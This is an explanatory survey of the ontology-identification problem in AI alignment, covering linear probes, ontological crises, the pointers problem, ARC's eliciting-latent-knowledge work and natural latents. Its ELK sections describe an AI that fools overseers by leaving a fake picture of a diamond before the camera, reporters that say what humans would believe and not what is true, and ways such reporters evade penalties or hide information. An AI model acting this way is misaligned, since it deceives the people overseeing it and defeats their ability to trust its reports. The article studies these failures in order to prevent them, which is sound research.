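# Translating one system's internal concepts into another's: a recurring problem in AI alignment

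## What is being translated, and why does alignment need it?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend. Much of its work runs into the same obstacle. People express their wishes and questions in human concepts, such as diamonds, cameras, honesty and harm, but a trained AI model computes with numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. Researchers have to connect the numbers to the concepts to find out whether a model has registered that a camera is faulty, or to give it a goal that concerns a diamond and not a picture of one. They have approached this problem in several ways and under several names, but each time they want a translation, a map from the internal states of one system to the concepts or states of another that preserves the information those states carry about the world.

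### One room, two models

Two programs receive pictures from a camera in a room and predict the next picture. The room has a door on one side, a window on the other and a cup in between. Both programs have to keep track of the cup even when something blocks the view. The cup's position is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity that a model of the world uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. One program stores the position as coordinates, x metres from the door and y metres from the back wall. The other stores one of three names, "by the door", "on the rug" or "by the window". The programs track the same cup but have different ontologies, where an ontology is the set of concepts or variables a system uses to describe the world.

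Coordinates convert easily into names. If x is below 1, the cup is by the door, if x is above 3, it is by the window, and otherwise it is on the rug. But any map from names back to coordinates can return at best a region, because "on the rug" covers two metres of floor.

Now suppose that the program with coordinates is a neural network. For each input, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation, and x need not have its own entry in that list. For example, the activation might consist of x + y, x − y, and the brightness of a lamp. No single entry gives x, the distance from the door, but half the sum of the first two entries does. This calculation is a linear map, which means that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

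The usual tool for finding the weights is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict one property from activations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard method for the linear case. It puts the activations for many inputs in a table A and the known values of the property in a table Y, then chooses the weights W that minimize the summed squared error ‖Y − AW‖². Given enough pictures labelled with the cup's position, this method would return the weights ½, ½ and 0 for x. The rule "x above 3" then picks out the window. Picking out the rug takes more than one weighted sum with one cut-off, because that only splits the room in two and the rug lies in the middle.

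Such probes can recover spatial information from language models, though how much depends on the information sought. Tehenan and colleagues fed a three-billion-parameter model sentences that state a spatial relation outright, like "The cup is above the table", and their linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, as well as non-linear ones did. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a starting point and a series of moves, then probed for the final coordinates, which the input did not state. In models of seven to eight billion parameters, linear probes explained at most 46% of the variance. For the direction that something faces after several rotations, the probes explained practically none, and the models answered those questions with about chance accuracy, so they probably held little of that information. Alignment researchers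 mostly want to read this harder kind of information, which the input does not state.

### The general form of the task

Every case in this literature has a source system, a target system, a class of permitted maps and a test of success. For an input i, write s(i) for the internal state of the source and t(i) for the matching state of the target. The task is to find a map f in the permitted class such that f(s(i)) agrees with t(i) by the chosen test, including on inputs that were not used to choose f. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, drew up a similar scheme from a survey of cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. They add a measurement step, since researchers often have only a measurement of a system, such as a brain scan, and not its full state.

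The class of permitted maps can determine the result. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Othello-GPT is a network of 25 million parameters that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves, and more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that non-linear probes could recover the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations, but linear probes did poorly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report that the best linear probe for black, white or empty was 75% accurate, compared with 62% for always picking the likeliest colour. The best non-linear probe reached 98.7%.

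Then they used a linear probe on the same network and activations, but changed the target to whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The probe reached 99.6%. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the disc's color. A poor score can mean that the information is missing, or only that the network uses different categories from the ones the researcher had in mind.

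Making the class of maps as wide as possible also causes a problem. A flexible enough map can compute the wanted concept itself from whatever information the activations contain, in which case its success reveals little about how the source represents anything. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) warn in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a map more complicated than the model can easily make up the structure people are looking for.

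Three questions follow from this set-up. One is existence: does the permitted class contain a good map at all? Between the two programs in the room it does in one direction only. Good predictions are no guarantee. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a run of numbers as rolls of a biased die while Bob predicts the same numbers with a big, messy neural network. They would give nearly the same odds on every bet, yet their internals could be entirely different. (The essay's title refers to a kind of latent for which a match between the two is guaranteed.)

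Another question is how many different maps fit equally well. Suppose that in every picture with a marked position, the lamp was on exactly when the cup stood by the window. A probe that reads only the lamp's brightness then scores as well as one that reads x, but the two give different answers once someone switches the lamp off. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that a version of this problem arises even in translating human languages, where rival translation manuals can all fit everything the speakers do.

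The remaining problem is telling a right map from a wrong one. In the room this is easy, because someone can switch off the lamp, look for the cup and discard the bad probe. Extra candidate maps therefore do no lasting harm where further tests are easy. Alignment researchers worry about cases where the model has information that its overseers lack and cannot get. More training on the model's answers does not solve this problem by itself. Friedl and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training.

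### Goals written in an old ontology

The problem entered the alignment literature as a question about goals. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose goal is defined over the states of one model of the world, and asked what happens to the goal when the agent replaces that model with a better one. For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and perhaps not objects at all, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. Programmers can avoid it by defining the goal over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. But the readings are only a proxy for what the programmers care about, and an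 agent may find it easier to manipulate the readings than to achieve what the programmers intended.

De Blanc proposed building a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U assigns a value to each old state, applying φ and then U assigns a value to each new state. To choose φ, de Blanc paired it with a map in the opposite direction and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give an answer close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should agree on what the sensors will show. A search program then looked for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

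In the worked example, an agent models a corridor as four squares in a row and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search for a mapping from the new squares to the old ones reached several different solutions from different starting points. The best of ten runs mapped the two left squares to the old two left squares, the two right squares to the old two right squares, and the middle square to the second and third old squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. This preserves the goal, since the right end has value 1 and every other square has value 0. The mapping would have worked less well if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, because the new middle square would then have a value of about a half, while the original goal gave every square a value of either 0 or 1.

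Even in the easy version, the old goal does not fully determine the new one. De Blanc allows, as something of a stretch, that the agent might stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than expected. This would be consistent with the old goal, because in a corridor of four squares the right end and the fourth square are the same place. De Blanc presented the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and meant it to start discussion of the subject.

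Later writers called the subject the ontology identification problem. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, illustrates it with an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, meaning carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of, or they may know and still be unable to find it inside the agent's model. If the agent can only consider hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, the simplest explanation it can find for quantum experiments is a huge computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates them. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside the computer. The same problem is likely to arise long before an agent revises its physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

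A reader objected in the comments that the puzzle is largely an artefact of the example, because nobody would hand-code a definition of diamond in a serious system, and whatever process taught the agent the concept could teach it again after the model changed. This seems right about hand-coded definitions, but the learning process must then teach the agent to identify diamond itself, not just things that look like diamond. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues instead that the name "ontology identification" covers problems of unequal difficulty. Many of them involve a change of granularity, as between coordinates and named places, which looks more tractable than losing a concept altogether.

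*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers the human's ontology rather than the agent's. People value things like trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which are latent variables in their models of the world, not raw sense data. They care about the true state of these things, not their own estimates of it, but an AI that learns from human judgements learns about the estimates. In Wentworth's example, a system shows people pictures of possible worlds, finds that they give lower ratings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and ends up preferring worlds where the killing goes unreported.

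An AI can aim at the things a person values only if those things exist. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, no arrangement of the world corresponds to what that person wants. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the human model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but an AI with a better model may have nothing in it for human values to refer to. Wentworth sees some reason for hope. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about the rest by examining one, so even an alien mind would have reason to recognize the pattern.

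Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially equivalent to ontology identification. They narrow it to plain cases, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and set aside edge cases where people themselves would not know what to say. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes*, one writer's overview from August 2026, still lists both the pointers problem and the survival of goals in a rebuilt model as open.

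### Where the task recurs

This task comes up in four main areas of current research. When people ask a model what it knows, the model's internal state has to be translated into the concepts a person would use to answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that stores what is at each position (x, y, z), and a human who thinks of a diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The right translation would check the positions one by one and name the diamond's location in the human's terms.

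Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, take activations as the source and try to attach human labels to them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* treats the valuable part of this work and the learning of human values as the same problem, that of finding a faithful map between the latents of two minds. When researchers compare models, the source and target are both networks, and a good map would let an auditor take a concept already found in one model and locate it in another. Neuroscientists usually take a network's activations as the source and recordings of brain activity as the target, often with a linear map between them.

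Papers that compare networks with each other or with brains tend to use "alignment" in a second sense. Muttenthaler and colleagues define representational alignment as the extent to which two systems' internal representations, or ways of encoding information, agree. Below, we call this agreement "representational similarity" and use "alignment" on its own to mean AI alignment.

Training can change how a model answers without changing how it represents the subject. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 251,334 human moral judgements. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, quickly brought the accuracy of the models' moral judgements to 69–78%. It barely changed the correlation between the models' pattern of similarities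 and the human one, which stayed at about 0.05. Training on the similarities directly raised the correlation to 0.24–0.28 but improved the judgements only a little.

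## Can an AI be trained to report what it knows in human terms?

One way to learn about a model's internal state is to train the model to describe it. Developers ask questions in ordinary language, and a trained component answers from what the model has already worked out. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues named the problem of making those answers honest "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mainly on alignment theory. The problem is still unsolved.

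### The vault and the two reporters

The running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow most of what the actuators do. The AI uses a neural network, called the predictor, to predict what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. It searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

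A plan that keeps robbers out gets a top rating, but so does a plan that lets a robber take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. More cameras would catch the cruder tricks, but the owner would then be in an arms race with the system that is supposed to guard the diamond.

The predictor can predict the false picture only if its computation reflects the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. The owner asks whether the diamond is still in the room and rejects any plan for which the reporter answers no, without needing to understand how the theft would work.

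To define what the reporter should do, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others and a probability rule for each variable. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first video and the actions, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes, and uses these to predict the second video. The human sees both videos and the actions and infers the rest in a different net. A training strategy meant to work for every predictor should work for this one, even though real neural networks are less tidy.

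In the example of the diamond's location, the predictor has one node for each position, and the human has a single node with three possible values: "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". Suppose the vault fills the positions where x, y and z all lie between 0 and 10 metres. A translation that finds the diamond at (4, 5, 1) returns "inside the vault". But if the nodes around (4, 5, 1) represent nylon on a robber's back, the answer should be "in the robber's pack", even though the diamond's coordinates are the same. The rule for the pack therefore has to check neighbouring nodes and be applied before the rule for the vault. If the diamond is several thousand kilometres away, the answer is "out of the country".

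The predictor usually has probabilities, so the translation adds them up. If the diamond has a 2% chance of being at each of five positions on the pedestal and a 90% chance of being somewhere in the pack, the human's node should show 10% vault and 90% pack.

A direct translator is a reporter that fills in the human's nodes with what the human ought to believe, given everything the predictor has worked out. A human simulator takes only the videos and actions from the predictor, reruns the human's inference on them, and reports what a person would believe after watching.

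### Why training does not separate them

Let s be the predictor's internal state in some situation, and o(s) the part that a person can see, which is the videos and actions. For a given question, T(s) is the direct translator's answer and H(o(s)) is the human simulator's. The developers can access the truth only through people who watch the videos, so every training label equals H(o(s)).

The human simulator matches these labels by construction, so its loss, the penalty for wrong answers during training, is zero. If the developers keep only situations so simple that people are sure of the answer and right about it, H(o(s)) is the truth in every training example. The predictor also models these situations correctly, so T(s) is the truth too. T(s) therefore equals H(o(s)) on every training example, and the direct translator's loss is also zero. The two reporters differ only when a plan fools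 the people watching, and the training set contains no such plans because nobody could label them correctly.

When the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better than the direct translator does. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and a trick with mirrors fools them in 50. The direct translator matches 9,950 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000. More data of the same kind brings more such mistakes, and correcting the labels can at best make the two fit equally well.

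Friedl and colleagues proved versions of both claims. They call an answer honest if no other answer is more probable given the observations, according to the agent's own model of the world. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions simulates the evaluator. Their impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator errs only outside training, so honest agents and simulators perform equally well during training. A method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may then produce the simulator. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, and it does not rule out methods that choose between agents based on their internals.

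The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so their ontologies do not differ. Agreement on concepts would therefore not be enough to make training select the honest reporter.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which the strategy produces a reporter that answers a plain question wrongly even though the predictor has the right answer. One such case is enough to reject the proposal. The researchers require a strategy to work even in the worst case because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI overtakes people, leaving too little time to replace it.

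The builder first proposes richer training data. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and labels the results. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the label wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons in the human's net, but does it better and checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fits the new data perfectly but fails later, when the AI exploits a property of transistors that no human knows about.

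AI assistants could teach people about the transistors. But training an AI to explain its discoveries may take far more compute than training one only to predict well. A future network might predict how proteins fold with much less compute than any system would need to explain why. ARC wants a solution that adds little to the cost of the unsafe system, because otherwise developers will be tempted to skip it.

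In that case people could search directly for the change to their own net that gives the best predictions, an idea called imitative generalization. The breaker replies that the best net may contain no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it would predict the video well but not know how to label anything except the video. The builder again faces the problem of the agent whose goals are written in an old ontology.

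Since more data has failed, the builder adds penalties that depend on how the reporter works. A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator when the predictor is simple, but favours the human simulator once the predictor is complex enough. The simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, so its size depends only on the human's net. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions get longer as the predictor grows. For example, the definition needed to count the people in a room is longer if the predictor represents molecules than if it represents solid bodies, and longer still if it represents atoms or fields.

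Penalizing computation time looks more promising, since the simulator must rerun a person's inference for each question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But in a net with 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to consult a great many to answer a single question, while the simulator may need only easy inference for the questions that people can label. Very hard questions do not necessarily help, because neither reporter could answer one that depends on an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones. A clever choice of questions might still make the simulator too slow.

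The builder can also use the order in which the predictor computes things. If the predictor works through events in the order they happen, it computes the theft before the finished video. The translator can stop at the theft, but the simulator needs the video, so the builder penalizes the reporter for every "downstream" step of the predictor's computation that it relies on. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever and will steal it only if nobody can notice. Rigging the camera settles what the owner will believe before it is settled whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops once it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so therefore finishes sooner than the honest one. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, training may select it.

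A direct translator works with only one predictor because it depends on what each of that predictor's nodes represents, while a simulator would work with many. The builder could penalize reporters that work with many predictors, but a simulator can evade the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the expected predictor and producing gibberish if it is not. The builder could instead compare answers across many situations and look for suspicious patterns, so that a dishonest reporter would have the harder task of keeping its answers consistent. ARC suspects that there is an efficient way to do this, though it calls its own argument far from watertight.

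In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to propose strategies. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that survived every counterexample so far, and warned that better data alone would probably not be enough. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. It also had new counterexamples to the main types of prizewinning proposal.

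One family of entries considered two worlds that produce the same video, but the diamond is missing from one of them. The simulator gives the same answers in both worlds and the direct translator does not, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by using the state as a random seed. If a person who saw the video would put the chance of theft at 10%, the reporter can answer "stolen" in a tenth of such cases, picked by irrelevant details of the state, so that its answers vary a great deal without revealing anything about the diamond.

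Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Another idea was to penalize sudden jumps in the reporter's answers. If a robber raises a screen faster and faster until it goes up between two frames, the simulator's answer flips although the world has barely changed. But a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences. Inserting "not" is a small change to a sentence that reverses its meaning, so an honest translation would have to jump too.

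Most of these counterexamples rely on the fact that honest translation can take more computational resources as the predictor grows, while imitating a person does not. They show that failure is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### What counts as the model's belief?

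The game takes for granted that the predictor has one set of beliefs to translate. But a capable predictor must also represent claims that it does not rely on as true. To foresee what a guard will do, it has to track what the guard thinks is in the vault. Its own view might also be spread over several specialized parts that disagree. A reporter could learn to read the guard's beliefs, answer every training question correctly because the guard is right in simple cases, and go wrong when a robber fools the guard. Such a reporter is neither a direct translator nor a simulator of the human overseer, so a penalty aimed at the simulator might miss it. (Philosophers have pressed a more radical worry, that a free enough choice of translation can make almost any theory come out true.)

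ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria for when a predictor knows a fact. Some feature of its computation should vary reliably with the fact, and that correlation should be the reason the predictor's loss is lower, both in general and on the input at hand. The guard's belief fails this test on the night of the theft, when it no longer varies with the diamond's location. The criteria help people judge a counterexample, but they do not specify which feature a training process should read. ARC holds that every existing proposal already fails in cases where nobody doubts what the model knows, so the doubtful cases can wait.

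A second dispute concerns the translator's complexity. Any training process searches only among reporters up to some level of complexity, so critics concluded that no training process is guaranteed to find the direct translator if it can be arbitrarily complex, as ARC's counterexamples assume. Christiano replied that the translator's complexity may grow without limit but probably not faster than the predictor's. For instance, it might always be a thousandth of the predictor's. If "knowledge" covers only what the predictor uses to lower its loss, the reporter should need little more than the relevant part of the predictor plus something for the human's model.

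One proposed way to make this precise is to score a piece of knowledge by the length of the program that extracts it from a record of the predictor's run, plus the logarithm of the program's running time. A program of length 6 that takes 8 steps gives a score of 6 + log₂ 8 = 9. A low score means the knowledge is easy to extract, in the way that a programmer can easily learn from a readable manual but not from an encrypted copy of it.

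Critics also objected that ARC's criteria exclude too much. Once a predictor has worked out that a screen covers the lens, it can forecast the video without tracking the diamond behind the screen, so by ARC's standard it may not know where the diamond is. The objection seems right, but the owner can instead ask whether the camera shows the real room. The predictor needs some representation of the screen to forecast the false picture, and an honest answer is enough to reject the plan.

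Another argument is that a guaranteed solution would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose a method always finds a reporter that never wrongly answers yes and that correctly answers yes in at least one case beyond its training data. The developers could add that case to the data and repeat until the reporter handled every case, including those that depend on human values nobody put into the data. For example, a surgical plan might turn a dog into its own mirror image, whose organs were all healthy but which could not digest any food on Earth, and the reporter would have to decide whether that dog was healthy. The argument's proponents did not claim to have proved that a solution is impossible, and ELK as ARC defines it does not require an answer here. A reporter may call such a case ambiguous, and the owner can choose a plan that avoids it.

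### Experiments with language models

While ARC worked on paper, others tested whether probes could find what language models treat as true. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without human labels altogether, which removes the labelling errors that favour a human simulator. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that a probe cannot simply detect the words "yes" and "no". It then trains a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to minimize

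(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from outputting ½ for every claim. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. The probes also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly. EleutherAI, an open research group, based its own ELK project on this method.

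But no term in the formula represents truth, and Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that other properties satisfy it equally well. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", a probe can set p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero. In their experiments, they added "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of the prompts, and the method often found a probe for the added word. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find Alice's opinion. Logical consistency therefore does not single out what the model itself holds true, so the problem of the guard's beliefs also arises in a real network.

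In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley, Kharchenko and Belrose (2023) built a test in which the model demonstrably has the right answer but gives a wrong one. They trained models on twelve datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly for "Alice". They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The best method, an ordinary supervised probe on pairs of contrasting statements, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

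These results are more encouraging than ARC's game would lead us to expect, because probes trained on easy, truthful cases did carry over to harder, untruthful ones. But the test is easier than the SmartVault problem. The researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, and training a model to answer correctly for Alice encourages it to keep those answers in an easily readable form. The set-up also didn't force the model to use concepts that people lack.

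### From reporters to explanations

Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that flags a model whose internal processing looks unusual, and it picked out the untruthful cases with an AUROC of 0.95. This resembles mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach ARC took after 2022. Suppose the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera because there is a diamond in front of the lens. A picture of a diamond stuck to the lens would produce the same video for a different reason. If developers could explain the normal forecast in terms of the predictor's computation, they could check whether the same explanation accounts for a new forecast.

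The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposed defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations specific enough to be useful, and then checking whether a given behaviour happens because of one. It identified finding the explanations as the main technical risk. As a small exercise, the center worked through how this approach might identify gliders, the patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, from the reasons for correlations in a model's output. In October 2024, Jacob Hilton's *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* still listed ELK as one of the organization's two central problems.

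By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had put most of its effort into an earlier step. Its researchers try to estimate how a network behaves from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. They want these estimates to be at least as accurate as those from testing the network on a sample of inputs. They call this the matching sampling principle, and they have an algorithm that often beats sampling for one simple type of network with random weights. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner", and acknowledges that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had described eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as philosophically sensible but hard to connect to any experiment on current models.

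Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help developers train on the causes of a behaviour and not just its appearance, which ELK needs. He writes that ARC has spent little time on this recently because the bottleneck is finding explanations in the first place. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

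Other groups have continued to train models to report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model. This persona can draw on the model's internal state, whereas an activation oracle would read that state from outside. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains the model under oversight of varying quality, tells it how good that oversight is, and then asks it in deployment to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. Whether that elicits the truth depends on how the model extrapolates. A model that imitates the best evaluator from its training would also fit the data, much like the breaker's reporter that reasons as well as possible in the human's net.

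*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that keeps statements of fact apart from reports of what somebody said. Developers could then ask whether the diamond is in the vault rather than what a person would write about it. Training penalizes the predictor when it assigns inconsistent probabilities to related statements. This resembles the consistency check in ARC's game and leaves open the same question of whether a false but consistent story is easier to produce than the true one. Another limitation acknowledged in the paper is that some internal representations might hold beliefs that the predictor cannot put into words.

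Recent measurements are encouraging within limits. *MechELK* (Park et al., 2026) reports that its interpretability method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's output is wrong or evasive. Researchers can compute this figure only where they already know the right answers, so it doesn't show whether the method works on the questions for which people would need ELK. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a model's belief about each case from many of its responses, then tested how much of that belief a single question about probability would reveal. For the best models, one answer accounted for over 90% of the predictive performance of the full inferred belief, while for weak models it accounted for much less. Capable models can evidently summarize the belief shown in the rest of their behaviour well. However, if a model consistently answered and acted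 on what its overseers would believe, this test would recover the overseers' belief and score it just as highly.

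## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

ARC's game mostly assumes that every human concept has some definition, however long, in the predictor's terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts have definitions in another agent's terms, without knowing how that agent thinks. They answer with a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them in completely different ways.

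### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the two halves of a long run of coin flips. They assign the same probability to every possible pair of observations. Alice explains the observations with a latent A and Bob with a latent B. The theorem gives the conditions under which A must be a function of B, so that anyone who knew B could work out A.

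It relies on two properties that a latent L may have. The first is mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).

L mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, once L is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. For example, a coin's bias mediates between two batches of its flips, because the batches are related only through the bias. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice's and Bob's latents each to mediate, so each must explain everything that connects the two observations.

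The second property is redundancy:

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Each part alone is enough to work out L. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, almost any small patch of the frame shows the frame's colour. A natural latent has both properties. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any two well-separated regions, and the detailed motions of their molecules are otherwise unrelated.

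Real latents rarely meet either condition exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate form, with errors in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence

D( P(L, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(L) P(X₁ | L) P(X₂ | L) ),

which measures how far the true distribution is from one in which L mediates perfectly. The redundancy errors are the conditional entropies H(L | X₁) and H(L | X₂), the average uncertainty about L that remains after seeing one part. For scale, a fair coin that nobody has looked at has an entropy of 1 bit.

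### Why the guarantee holds

The main step is to show that a latent that mediates always determines a latent that is redundant. Let M mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let R be redundant, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Fix any value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But those two quantities are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies. Once M is fixed, then, R has a single possible value. In the approximate case the leftover uncertainty is small:

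H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of M and ε_red is a limit on both redundancy errors of R.

Half of the theorem follows at once. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines Alice's.

The other half shows that Alice gets this guarantee only if A is natural. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent. Once he knows X₁, nothing about it is left to vary with X₂, so X₁ mediates. X₂ mediates for the same reason. If A has to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁ and of X₂, which makes it redundant. Since A also mediates, it is natural.

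The guarantee covers only translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, because Bob's may contain much more, just as coordinates in a room contain more information than place names. But if both latents are natural over the same two parts, each determines the other. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* illustrates this with 2,000 rolls of a die. The die's bias is the smallest summary of the first thousand rolls that keeps everything relevant to the second thousand, and also the largest piece of information that either thousand can supply alone.

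### Three cases

Suppose X₁ consists of a shared bit S and a private bit, and X₂ consists of the same S and another private bit. All three bits are independent fair coin flips. S is a natural latent, since either part reveals it and the parts have nothing else in common. Bob might use S alone, S and one private bit, or all three bits, and S can be recovered in each case.

Now let X₁ and X₂ be single fair bits that agree 90% of the time. Redundancy requires f₁(X₁) to equal f₂(X₂) for every pair of values that can occur. Here all four pairs can occur, so the only redundant latent is a constant. A constant leaves the two bits correlated, so it doesn't mediate, and no exact natural latent exists.

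Approximate latents have large errors here. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits. Using X₁ as the latent removes that error but leaves a redundancy error of 0.469 bits, because X₂ does not fully determine X₁. No other function of the two bits has a smaller total error. If Alice used X₁ and Bob used X₂, they would agree on every prediction and each latent would fully explain the correlation, but Bob's best guess at the value of Alice's latent would be wrong one time in ten.

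Wentworth and Lorell's worked example falls between these two. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch predicts that median well but not perfectly, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. Nearly all of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which either result is likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so by the general formula it determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

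The formula gives a loose bound here. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the first batch from the second, so they can predict the median at least as well as someone who has seen only the second batch. This lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, and calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits.

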